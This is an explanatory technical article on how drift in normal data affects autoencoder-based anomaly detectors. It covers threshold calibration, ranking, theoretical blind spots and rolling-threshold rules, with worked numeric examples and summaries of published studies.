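# Autoencoder reconstruction error as an anomaly score when normal data changes over time

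## Reconstruction error as a score, and what it means for normal data to drift

Anomaly detection finds observations that depart from normal behaviour, such as a fraudulent card payment, a cracked part on a production line, or an intruder's traffic on a company network. Labelled examples of such events are scarce, and the next fault or attack may look unlike any earlier one, so most methods learn what normal data looks like and treat whatever fits badly as suspect. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines normal behaviour as a probability distribution over possible inputs, and an anomaly as a point in a region where that distribution assigns very little probability.

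The autoencoder, one of the most widely used tools for anomaly detection, is a neural network that learns to compress an input and then rebuild it from the compressed form. If it learns only from normal data, it should rebuild normal inputs well and others badly, so the size of the mistake, called the reconstruction error, can serve as an anomaly score. But the training data come from one period, and normal behaviour changes as companies install new software, sensors age and customers develop new habits. These changes can affect the errors of normal inputs and of anomalies differently, so the effect on the score depends on both.

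### How an autoencoder scores an input

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into a shorter list of d numbers, the code. The decoder turns the code back into a list of n numbers, x̂. Training adjusts both parts in small steps to lower the average reconstruction error over a set of normal examples. Because the code is shorter than the input, the network cannot copy every possible input, and it gets low errors only by exploiting regularities in the examples. The error of a single input is the mean squared difference

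s(x) = (1/n) · [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²].

For time series, the usual practice is to feed the autoencoder a window of consecutive readings and average the squared reconstruction error over the window, as *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) gives a toy example in which every normal point has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). A linear autoencoder can rebuild these points perfectly from a single number, so their error is 0. It rebuilds the anomaly (3, 1) as (2, 2), the nearest point on the diagonal, which gives an error of (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. However, (100, 100) also gets an error of 0 because it lies on the diagonal, even though it is far from all the training data. The rule that anomalies reconstruct worse is therefore an assumption, and it can fail before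 the normal data has drifted.

A second assumption is that the training data are normal, though often nobody has checked. Ruff and colleagues model such data as a mixture in which a share η is anomalous, and they call this contamination. Contamination matters more when a model keeps learning after deployment, because each update can add anomalies to the training data.

### From a score to an alarm

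The detector raises an alarm when the score s(x) is greater than a threshold T. Operators usually have too few known anomalies to tune T on them, so they set it to a high quantile of the errors on normal data. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses the 95th percentile of the errors on the training data, which leaves one training input in twenty above T. Held-out normal data are safer because networks tend to reconstruct their training examples slightly better than new ones, which makes a threshold set from training errors too low.

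The quantile is itself an estimate, and Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, calculates how much margin it needs. With 150 held-out scores and a target of 10% false alarms, the plain quantile would be the 135th score in ascending order. Deng's rule uses the 142nd, which gives at least 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate stays within the target. For a target of 1%, even the largest of 150 scores does not give that confidence. The largest of m scores falls below the true 99th percentile with probability 0.99 to the power m, which drops under 5% only when m reaches 299. The guarantee assumes that scores for future normal data follow the same distribution as the held-out scores, and Deng states that it does not extend to a shift.

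The threshold T can vary even when the data does not shift. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examined two detectors, Argus and Euler, that set T from a random sample of events. When the sample is small, the same system raises different alerts and catches different attack campaigns from run to run.

Six invented scores illustrate the usual measures. Four normal inputs score 2, 4, 6 and 10, and two anomalies score 5 and 11. Suppose the operator tolerates false alarms on one in four normal inputs and so sets the threshold T = 6. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags. Only the 10 exceeds 6, so the rate is 25%, and specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate, is 75%. Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, which is 50% because it catches the 11 and misses the 5. The G-mean is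 the square root of recall times specificity, here √(0.5 × 0.75), or about 0.61. It is low whenever either factor is low, and it is zero for a detector that flags everything or nothing.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal input, so it needs no threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5. Two anomalies and four normal inputs make eight pairs. The anomaly at 5 scores above only the normal inputs at 2 and 4, and the anomaly at 11 scores above all four, so AUC is 6/8, or 0.75.

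In *Bounded AUKS*, Zhang and Du (2026) write the false alarm rate and recall as functions of the threshold. The false alarm rate depends only on the distribution of normal scores, and recall only on the distribution of anomaly scores. An operator with plenty of normal data but no known anomalies can therefore estimate the false alarm rate, but not recall or AUC, which depends on both distributions.

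### What it means for normal data to drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that produces the data. Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Model Pooling for Online Deep Anomaly Detection*, define it as a change in P(x, y), the joint probability of an input x and its label y, where the label is "normal" or "anomalous". Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), drift can be a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), in the boundary between normal and anomalous, P(y | x), or in both.

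Drift also varies in pace. Abrupt drift replaces one distribution with another at a definite moment, while gradual drift takes time. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes incremental drift, in which the data pass through intermediate states with no clear line between old and new, though some researchers count this as gradual drift. In recurrent drift, an old pattern returns after an absence. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud patterns that spike every year around Black Friday.

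That example concerns the anomalies, but for a detector trained only on honest purchases, the change that matters is in honest shopping, which also looks unusual that week. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, call this normality shift, meaning concept drift in the normal data. They argue that a detector trained without anomalies is immune to drift in the anomalies but is harmed more when normality shifts. "Immune" is a little strong. The training does not go out of date when attackers change their methods, but recall can still fall if the new attacks reconstruct well.

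Han and colleagues also observed everyday drift in system logs from the control network of a Chinese electricity company, which they monitored from October 2021 to February 2022. Around the ninth week, a system update changed the order in which one device ran its services, and false alarms on that device rose from 68 in the first week to 3,071 in the ninth. A second device drifted gradually as the number of users and their use of a file-transfer service changed, and its weekly false alarms rose from 45 to 1,027. A third device barely changed, and its false alarms rose from 14 to 25. The detector was DeepLog, which predicts the next log entry rather than reconstructing its input, so these figures are not direct evidence about autoencoders. The mechanism is the same, though, in that legitimate behaviour moved outside what the model had learned.

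Ruff and colleagues distinguish an anomaly, which comes from some other process, from a novelty, which comes from a new region of a normal distribution that is itself evolving. For a model of cats, a dog is an anomaly and a new breed of cat is a novelty. An anomaly should trigger an alarm, while a novelty should lead to a model update, yet they point out that essentially the same methods detect both. Most of the difficulty in handling drift without labels arises because a large reconstruction error looks the same whether an intruder or a software update caused it.

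### Ranking and calibration

An operator needs anomalies to score above current normal data (ranking) and the threshold to give the intended alarm rate (calibration). Drift can spoil the calibration while leaving the ranking intact.

If drift doubles all six scores in the earlier example, the normal inputs score 4, 8, 12 and 20, and the anomalies score 10 and 22. The order of the scores doesn't change, so AUC is still 0.75. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that AUC generally depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. However, the old threshold of 6 now flags three of the four normal inputs. Moving T to 12 restores every measure to its old value.

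Now suppose that drift doubles only the normal scores and leaves the anomalies at 5 and 11. The anomaly at 5 scores higher than one normal input and the anomaly at 11 scores higher than two, so AUC falls to 3/8, which is worse than guessing. Moving T to 12 brings the false alarm rate back to 25%, but the detector then misses both anomalies. Any threshold low enough to catch the one at 11 would also flag at least half of the normal inputs.

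| Situation | T | False alarm rate | Recall | G-mean | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 6 | 25% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| All scores double | 6 | 75% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| All scores double, T moved | 12 | 25% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Only normal scores double | 6 | 75% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.375 |
| Only normal scores double, T moved | 12 | 25% | 0% | 0 | 0.375 |

With the old threshold, both kinds of drift produce a 75% false alarm rate, so an operator who watches only the false alarms cannot tell whether a new threshold would fix the problem.

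Real detectors can also rank images well and still have an unreliable threshold. Deng tested three image detectors, none of them an autoencoder, on photographs of industrial surfaces. On one type of image, the best detector had an AUC of 0.974 and caught 70.7% of small point defects at its calibrated threshold. Over three random splits of the data, its AUC varied by about 0.006, while its recall ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. The AUC covers every defect type and the recall only point defects, so the two figures describe slightly different tasks, but the recall was much less stable. Zhang and Du add that a detector can have an AUC of 1.0 whether the gap between the highest normal score and the lowest anomaly score is wide or very narrow. If the gap is narrow, a small rise in the normal scores is enough to push them over the threshold.

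The choice of measure therefore limits what a study of drift can detect. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) separates measures computed after thresholding, which evaluate the detector and its threshold together, from those computed directly from the raw scores, which evaluate the detector alone. Han and colleagues reasonably chose AUC for their network-intrusion tests because rates at a single threshold depend heavily on where the threshold is set. But a study that reports only AUC cannot detect a threshold that has gone wrong, and one that reports only G-mean cannot distinguish the two kinds of drift in the table, because G-mean falls in both.

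### Three ways to fail

Threshold miscalibration occurs when a fixed threshold no longer gives the alarm rate the operator set it to produce. Operators can detect it without any anomalies by checking the false alarm rate on recent inputs that someone can confirm are normal. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) measures the calibration error, which is the absolute gap between the actual and intended rates. In the doubled example, this is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. *Catching Every Ripple* (2026) presents a detector for data streams that adjusts its threshold as the data change to address this failure.

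A model is stale when it no longer scores anomalies above current normal data, so that no threshold helps. AUC can reveal this, but it should be computed on recent data, because an AUC over the whole record mixes normal scores from before and after the drift. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) computes it over the last 1,000 inputs of a stream. This is sensible, but the window can hold too few anomalies. In the paper's streams with an anomaly rate of 0.1%, it holds one on average. Detectors in service usually have even fewer confirmed anomalies to test against. The electricity company's logs came with no confirmed attacks, so we can tell from the 3,071 false alarms that the detector's threshold had stopped working, but not whether a higher one would have been enough.

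The remaining failure is a harmful update. An operator who suspects drift can continue training the existing model on recent data (incremental updating), train again on a chosen mix of old and new data (retraining), or replace the model with a newly initialised one trained on data from after the drift (a reset). Any of these can make the anomaly detector worse. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a single drift detector falsely signalled drift. The system replaced its models with new ones trained on the small buffer of inputs saved since the first warning, and G-mean dropped because the discarded models had learned from much more data.

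Only a comparison with an un-updated copy of the old model, on the same later data, reveals such harm. Comparing the updated model with its own past scores doesn't work because the data have changed too. The comparison also has to run for some time. Han and colleagues tested an incremental method called UNLEARN on an autoencoder-based detector of network intrusions, with traffic from 2006 to 2015. After one update on data from 2011, the model did better than the un-updated copy on that year's test data but worse on the 2013 data.

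## What theory says reconstruction error can register

Normal data can drift far in one direction without changing its reconstruction errors, while a much smaller drift in another direction can multiply them. A short calculation gives the exact effect for a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply by weights and add constants. Most autoencoders in use are nonlinear, but many of their failures have a counterpart in the linear case.

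### Drift along and across the learned subspace

Let μ be the mean of the training data. Once training has reached the optimum, a linear autoencoder with a code of d numbers keeps the d directions in which the data vary most around μ and discards the rest. These directions span the learned subspace, which is a line when d is 1 and a plane when d is 2. The network rebuilds an input x as the nearest point of that subspace,

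x̂ = μ + P(x − μ),

where the matrix P projects onto the d directions. Write I for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The part of x that the network fails to rebuild is then (I − P)(x − μ), and the score is its squared length divided by n:

s(x) = ‖(I − P)(x − μ)‖² / n.

Now suppose that normal data drift to a new mean μ′ and a new covariance Σ′ (the matrix of their variances and covariances), while the network stays as it was. Split x − μ into (x − μ′) + (μ′ − μ) and expand the square. The cross term averages to zero, because x − μ′ does. The first part contributes the variance of the new data outside the subspace, which is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (I − P)Σ′. The second part is a constant. So

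mean normal error = [tr((I − P)Σ′) + ‖(I − P)(μ′ − μ)‖²] / n.

Both terms contain I − P, which removes any component along the subspace. A change in the mean or spread of normal data therefore affects the average error only to the extent that it lies outside the subspace.

If two sensors measure the same quantity, normal pairs of readings lie near the diagonal. An autoencoder with a one-number code learns the diagonal, and if the noise across it has a variance of 0.01, the mean normal error is 0.01/2 = 0.005. If the quantity rises and both readings go up by 3, the drift (3, 3) lies along the diagonal, so the mean error stays at 0.005. If a technician instead recalibrates the sensors so that one reads 0.3 higher and the other 0.3 lower, the drift (0.3, −0.3) is a tenth as long but lies entirely across the diagonal. Its squared length is 0.18, so the mean error rises to (0.01 + 0.18)/2 = 0.095,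 19 times its old value.

The direction of the drift also determines whether anomalies still stand out. Suppose fault A adds (0.3, −0.3) to a normal pair of readings and fault B adds (−0.3, 0.3). The same formula gives the mean error for each fault.

| Situation | Normal readings | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Drift of (3, 3) | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
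| Drift of (0.3, −0.3) | 0.095 | 0.365 | 0.005 |

After the recalibration, fault A still scores well above normal readings, and a higher threshold would be enough to catch it. Fault B cancels the recalibration and puts the readings back on the diagonal, where the old model reconstructs them almost perfectly. If the noise is Gaussian, the AUC for fault B falls from 0.997 to 0.003. The same drift therefore leaves the model only miscalibrated for fault A but stale for fault B. Long records are needed to tell how often real detectors lose their ranking in this way, and a later section covers them.

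A rise in the mean error does not identify the kind of drift. If the sensors kept their calibration but the noise variance perpendicular to the diagonal grew from 0.01 to 0.19, the mean error would also be 0.095.

### Low errors far from the training data

The linear formula also implies that detection is limited when nothing has drifted. If v is any vector along the learned subspace, the point μ + v has zero error, however long v is. Bouman and Heskes use this to prove that points with zero error can lie arbitrarily far from all the training data. They take a point at the outer edge of the training data, project it onto the subspace and move outwards along the subspace. The distance to every training point grows without limit, while the error stays at zero. The point (100, 100) in their toy example, described earlier, is one such point.

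The general proof covers only linear networks. For nonlinear networks, Bouman and Heskes offer one constructed case, plots and experiments. Most current networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network can behave like a linear one there and reconstruct a strip of points that extends away from the data. In small two-dimensional test sets, Bouman and Heskes found such regions well outside the data, with lower errors than much of the area that normal points occupied. The strip need not extend forever, because the encoder and decoder may not match exactly that far from the data.

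A network with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, did better, and its low-error region ended roughly where the data ended. When the normal data formed two clusters, however, the network also reconstructed points in a band between them, with lower error than many normal points.

Bouman and Heskes then turned to MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. To look for failures, they went through a grid of possible codes, decoded each one into an image, and measured how well the network rebuilt that image. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training digit was 8.47. With a network trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits scored 0.022, against a minimum of 1.61. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a true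 mean squared error could not exceed 1. The figures are probably sums over pixels, and the ratios are what count.)

A deliberate search found these anomalies, and the network's own decoder generated them, so the experiment shows that blind spots exist but not that ordinary anomalies often fall into them. The effect also varied with the random seed and the choice of digits, and in some runs a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One region of low error near the edge of the 1s contained slanted 1s, which are normal. Generalising to such digits is useful for a detector that has to cope with drift, because a mild change in handwriting would not set off alarms. However, the operator cannot get this tolerance without some risk that the network will also reconstruct anomalies well.

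Autoencoders also miss anomalies that weren't designed to evade detection. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained an ordinary autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. When they tested it on photographs of house numbers, its AUC was 0.175, so the house numbers usually had lower errors than the normal photographs. On images of a single shade of grey, the AUC was 0.006. Simple images are easy to reconstruct, even if the training data contained nothing like them.

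In a more recent example from particle physics, *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes an autoencoder trained on simulated jets (sprays of particles) from known top-quark processes and tested on simulated jets from a hypothetical kind of dark matter. At the point in training where the error on normal jets was lowest, the AUC was close to 0.5, whether the code had six, five, four, three or two numbers. The AUC had risen early in training and then fallen back. Continued training can therefore lower the errors on normal data while worsening the ranking, even when nothing has drifted.

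### The shape of the data

High errors on normal data can also be unavoidable. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (Batson, Haaf and colleagues, 2021) explains why with points on a circle. An autoencoder with a continuous encoder and a one-number code cannot reconstruct the whole circle, even though one number, the angle, is enough to identify each point. The code is a position on a line, and a point that travels once around the circle ends where it began, so its code must move along the line and back. Two different arcs of the circle therefore share the same codes, and the decoder can rebuild only one of them correctly. Training makes the other arc as short as it can, but does not eliminate it.

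In their experiment with 1,000 evenly spaced points, the errors in this small "break" region were about a thousand times those of a typical point, although nothing about the points there was unusual. The break persisted when they changed the network's width and depth, the type of unit and the training algorithm. Random initialisation determined its position when the training points were evenly spread, but when one part of the circle had few training points, the break formed there.

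That last result matters for drift because daily and yearly cycles also form loops. A network trained mostly on daytime data would tend to put its break at night. If activity later shifted towards night, normal inputs would move into the region with the highest errors, even though the loop had not changed. Batson and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from where they found the break.

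The same paper shows the opposite failure, in which anomalies fit smoothly into the learned shape. Physicists often look for a new particle as an excess of collisions at one mass, a method called a bump hunt. Batson and colleagues simulated collisions that produce three particles, removed a band of masses from the training data, and tested the autoencoder on collisions from the middle of that band. The autoencoder interpolated across the gap, and the errors on these events had almost the same distribution as those on normal events. A threshold in the sparse upper tail of the errors flagged 0.074% of the anomalous events and about 0.033% of the normal ones.

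A larger code does not reliably solve either problem. For the circle, a two-number code removes the break, but the input itself has only two numbers, so the network can copy any input and cannot detect anomalies. In the bump hunt, a larger code gave the anomalies even lower errors than the background. Taking the median error of many networks would help with the breaks, which fall in different places in different networks, but every network would still interpolate across the gap. Batson and colleagues conclude that an operator needs to know something about the shape of the data to interpret the errors. They do not dismiss autoencoders for physics, where others had used them successfully on images of jets.

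### Remedies that restrict what the network can rebuild

The CMS physicists describe the ideal score as one that rises wherever the density of the training data falls. Ordinary training does not aim for this, because it lowers errors on the training data without directly constraining errors elsewhere. *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection* (2016) describes another problem. In the kind of model it examines, reconstruction error corresponds to how steeply the density changes around a point, not to how low the density is. The error can therefore also be small in a flat region of low density, where the detector would miss an outlier.

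A tighter bottleneck limits how much information the code can carry. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) argue in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that the code should hold exactly as much information as normal data contain. A code that holds less cannot rebuild normal inputs, and one that holds more has room for signs of disease. On a set of chest X-rays, shrinking the code from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUC from 0.605 to 0.729, but shrinking it to a single number lowered the AUC to 0.665. On brain scans with tumours, the best size was 32, with an AUC of 0.871. The AUC was 0.708 with 4 numbers and 0.366, which is worse than guessing, with one.

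The best code size therefore depends on the data, and Cai and colleagues could identify it only from test results that included known anomalies. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, notes that existing approaches still choose the size this way, which an operator without labelled anomalies cannot do. By the same theory, drift can also make a code that suits today's normal data too small, if it makes normal data more varied.

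Earlier experiments had already cast doubt on whether a bottleneck is necessary. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, tried codes larger than the input, and skip connections that let information bypass the code. In their experiments, neither change made the network copy every input, contrary to a common belief. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as anomalies, skip connections raised the AUC of an ordinary autoencoder from 0.686 to 0.816. With pictures of clothing as normal data and handwritten digits as anomalies, they lowered it from 0.986 to 0.912. Neither design is better on every dataset, and choosing between them again requires labelled anomalies.

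**A memory module** forces the decoder to reconstruct each input from stored codes of normal data, which the network learns during training. In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019), the network compares the input's code with the stored codes, weights them by similarity, sets small weights to zero, and passes the weighted average to the decoder. A network trained on images of the digit 5 turns a 9 into a 5, which produces a large error. With the module, average AUC rose from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10, and AUC on one set of surveillance videos rose from 0.917 to 0.941.

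Later results were less favourable. Cai and colleagues compared the memory module with a plain autoencoder on four medical datasets. When both used a 16-number code, the memory module did slightly better on the two sets of chest X-rays and worse on the two sets of brain scans, in one case by a wide margin (0.639 against 0.826). A plain autoencoder with the best code size beat it on all four. That last comparison somewhat favours the plain autoencoder, because Cai and colleagues tuned the code size only for that model, and did so on test results. Bouman and Heskes add that the memory makes the network much worse at rebuilding inputs in general. The memory also stays fixed once training ends, so after drift the network rebuilds a new kind of normal input as an old one and gives it a high error.

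**A distance in the code space** is meant to catch points that lie far from the training data along the learned subspace. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, added a second term to the score that measures how many standard deviations an input's code lies from the average training code, allowing for correlations between the numbers in the code. They trained a separate network on each of the ten MNIST digits and treated the other digits as anomalies. The combined score gave a higher AUC than reconstruction error alone for eight digits. The AUC was almost unchanged for the digit 1 and fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5.

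A distance from the average code would not expose Bouman and Heskes's blend of 0 and 1, because the blend's code lay at the border between the codes of the two normal digits. In the two-sensor example, if normal readings vary along the diagonal with a variance of 1, the drift of (3, 3) moves the average code by 4.2 standard deviations. The combined score would register this drift, which reconstruction error misses, but it would also raise alarms about a harmless rise in the quantity that both sensors measure.

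**A normalised autoencoder** treats the reconstruction error as a statement about probability. Yoon and colleagues, who introduced it in their 2021 paper, assign each input the density

p(x) = exp(−s(x)/T) / Ω,

where T is a constant and Ω is the sum (strictly, the integral) of exp(−s(x)/T) over all possible inputs. Because the density has to total 1, the network cannot give a low error to everything. Training maximises the density of the normal examples. In practice, each step lowers the errors of real training inputs and raises the errors of artificial inputs that an algorithm samples from the model's own density. If the network rebuilds some unwanted kind of input well, that kind has a high density, so it turns up among the samples and its error goes up.

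Yoon and colleagues tested their modified autoencoder by training it on nine of the ten MNIST digits, treating the remaining one as the anomaly, and repeating this for each digit. Its average AUC was 0.955, against 0.677 for an ordinary autoencoder. With photographs as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, its AUC was 0.920, against 0.175 for the ordinary autoencoder.

The CMS physicists found the method hard to train on their jets. Once the errors of the training jets had reached their minimum, the network could improve its training objective only by making the errors of the artificial samples ever larger, and training diverged. A modified objective stopped this, but after about 4,000 passes through the data, the AUC began to fall while the objective still looked perfect, so the decline would have been missed without labelled anomalies to compute the AUC.

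They solved this by training on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the artificial samples would have to be moved to match the real data. Training was then stable, and the AUC peaked where this distance was smallest, so they could choose when to stop training without using any anomalies. Computing the distance took about 90% of the training time. They tested one kind of normal data and one family of simulated anomalies, neither of which changed over time.

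### Why one high error has two explanations

Suppose the two sensors read (2.3, 1.7). The error is 0.09, which is 18 times the mean normal error before drift. This could be a normal reading of (2, 2) to which fault A has added (0.3, −0.3), or an ordinary reading taken just after the technician recalibrated the sensors. The score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the input and the network's weights, which are identical.

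A better detector does not remove the ambiguity if it still compares each input only with the old training data. Yoon and colleagues, like Ruff and colleagues, define an outlier by its low density, and density depends on the distribution. The reading is an outlier under the distribution before the recalibration and typical under the one after it, and the detector has learned only the earlier distribution.

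In their test on handwritten digits, an AUC of 0.955 is a success if the digit left out of training is an anomaly. But if a post office has begun to handle a tenth digit, the same AUC measures how consistently the detector treats the new normal data as anomalous. The remedies that make an autoencoder better at flagging anomalies can therefore also make it more likely to flag new normal data.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged input is an anomaly rather than new normal data equal the odds before seeing the score, multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is the probability of such a score among anomalies divided by its probability among new normal inputs. If fault A and the recalibration shift the readings by the same amount, the ratio is 1 and the score does not change the odds. Usually the operator cannot calculate the ratio, because the old training data contain no information about what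 the new normal data will look like.

The operator cannot tell from a long run of high errors alone whether the cause is a permanent fault A or the recalibration, because both raise the average error to 0.095. Telling them apart requires an assumption from outside the scores, and three are common.

*Persistence* is the assumption that anomalies are brief or rare, so a lasting change must be drift. It needs no labels and is easy to automate, but the operator must wait to see whether a change lasts. The assumption fails for lasting anomalies, such as a worn bearing or an intruder who stays on a network for months. A system that retrains on whatever persists will learn these anomalies as normal. It also misclassifies legitimate one-day events, such as an annual stocktake, as anomalies.

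*Labels* come from a person who inspects some of the flagged inputs. If an inspector draws 20 flagged inputs at random and finds all of them normal, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the flagged inputs are anomalies, because a share of 14% or more would produce 20 normal inputs in a row less than 5% of the time. Such a result is good evidence that normal data have shifted, but a rare attack could easily be among the flagged inputs that nobody inspected.

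*Knowledge of the system* can explain a change before anyone inspects the data. In the electricity company's logs, false alarms on one device rose sharply around the week of a system update, and a maintenance record would have connected the two. It can also help rule out explanations. If nobody has touched the sensors, a sudden disagreement between them is more likely to be a fault than a new calibration. These inferences are only as reliable as the records, and a log entry that explains most of the high errors does not show that all of them have the same cause. An intrusion during a scheduled update, for example, produces high errors when the operator expects harmless ones.

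## How a fixed threshold goes out of calibration, and what a moving one repairs

When a maintenance record explains a rise in the errors and the operator judges the rise harmless, the model may still rank anomalies above normal inputs. But the threshold T was set at a quantile of the old errors, so it no longer gives the intended alarm rate. The difference between the actual and intended rates depends on the size of the drift and on how many independent directions contribute to the error.

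### How quickly false alarms multiply

A linear autoencoder with n inputs and a code of d numbers leaves k = n − d directions outside the learned subspace. If the normal data are Gaussian with the same variance σ² in each of these directions, the error is σ²/n times a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the squares of k independent standard Gaussian numbers. With one degree of freedom, as in the two-sensor example, its 99th percentile is 6.63, so a threshold of T = 6.63σ²/n gives 1% false alarms.

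If σ² doubles while the network and T stay the same, an error exceeds T whenever the chi-squared variable exceeds 3.32, half its old limit, which happens 6.9% of the time. With 20 degrees of freedom, the 99th percentile is 37.57, and the variable exceeds half of that about 54% of the time. The table gives the daily false alarms for a system that receives 100,000 normal inputs a day.

| Degrees of freedom | T as a multiple of the mean error | No drift | Variance doubles | Variance halves |
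|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 1,000 | 6,900 | 27 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1,000 | 18,300 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1,000 | 53,600 | 0 |

A sum of many squares stays close to its mean, so the 99th percentile is only a little above the mean, and a modest rise in the errors pushes most normal inputs past it. The 54% is therefore not an extreme case. *Edge Triggering in IoT Mesh Networks* (2026) describes a small autoencoder that compresses frames of 128 numbers into eight, with T fixed at the 99th percentile of the errors on noise. In its simulations, the noise power drifts by up to 6 decibels, a factor of four, and the errors rise with no event present. If the noise were spread evenly over all 120 remaining directions, a 10% rise in its variance would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to about 6%.

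Real errors are rarely this regular. Correlated directions behave like a smaller number of independent ones, and the errors of a nonlinear network may have a heavier tail, which puts T further above the mean and weakens the effect. The problem in the last column of the table is easier to overlook in practice, because false alarms vanish when normal data become less variable. But T is then too high, and the detector misses anomalies that a recalibrated threshold would catch.

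Reported changes in the false alarm rate range from slight to severe. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) froze the model and the threshold of a detector for tampering in networks of linked accounts. After simulated drift, its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 6.1% on one dataset and 7.1% on another. Sánchez Andreu (2026), in *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, set a threshold for 0.1% false alarms on early recordings of bearings and applied it to other normal recordings from the same test runs. The actual rates in three runs were 0.05%, 0.5% and 16.6%. Drift may not explain all of that gap, because the study used the same 120 recordings to fit the model and set the threshold.

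If drift leaves the ranking of scores unchanged, moving T repairs the detector completely. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested this on a detector that finds manipulated photographs by checking whether a network's layers agree with each other. With the original threshold, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% under mild changes of brightness and contrast, but rose too high after severe pixelation or added noise. Recomputing the threshold from harmless images with the same kind of change brought all five rates to between 4.50% and 5.36%, without changing the detector. The experiment used thousands of images known to be harmless, whereas the rules below are meant to achieve the same with an unlabelled stream.

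### Thresholds computed from recent scores

**A rolling quantile** keeps a window of the last w scores and sets the threshold T to their 99th percentile, or another level the operator chooses. The rule assumes that the next normal scores will resemble those in the window and that anomalies in the window are rare.

A rolling threshold reacts faster when scores rise than when they fall. With a window of 1,000 scores, 20 degrees of freedom, and a variance that suddenly doubles, a fixed threshold would raise about 540 alarms over the next 1,000 normal inputs. The rolling one would raise roughly 50, against 10 in steady conditions, because a couple of dozen high scores are enough to start pushing the 99th percentile up. If the variance later drops back, the old high scores keep the threshold high until nearly all of them have left the window, and the detector is too insensitive for most of that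 time. A shorter window recovers sooner, but the 99th percentile of 100 scores depends almost entirely on the largest one or two.

**The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation** is the rule that Li and colleagues use in their detector, whose stream results come later. The detector is a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution, and its score adds to the reconstruction error a penalty that keeps these distributions close to a standard Gaussian. After each update, Li and colleagues recompute

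T = mean(L) + std(L),

where L is the set of scores in a sliding window of 1,000 to 3,000 recent inputs. They present it as a heuristic, on the grounds that the error distribution and the anomaly rate are both unknown and changing.

The rule doesn't set a target alarm rate, so the rate depends on the shape of the error distribution. For chi-squared errors, a threshold one standard deviation above the mean gives an alarm rate of 12% with one degree of freedom and 16% with 20. At two standard deviations, the rates are 5.0% and 3.7%. The rates stay the same if drift multiplies all the errors by a constant, but change if drift alters the shape of the distribution.

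A few extreme errors can also raise T a lot. Suppose normal errors have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.32, as with 20 degrees of freedom, so that T is 1.32. If 1% of the window consists of anomalies with an error of 10, the mean rises to 1.09, the standard deviation to 0.95, and T to 2.04. The new T is above the 99th percentile of the normal errors, and an anomaly with an error of 1.9 would now go undetected. Li and colleagues consider this increase an advantage, because a higher threshold separates large anomalies better from normal inputs.

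Li and colleagues compared this rule with others while keeping the rest of the method fixed. They tested thresholds at the 60th, 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles, and at the mean plus one or two standard deviations, with anomalies making up 1% of the data. Performance generally improved with the percentile on two of the datasets, handwritten digits and a synthetic stream called Sea, but the trend was different on Forest, which describes the tree cover of plots of land. The mean plus one standard deviation did well on all three datasets, while two standard deviations gave more variable results and missed anomalies on the digits.

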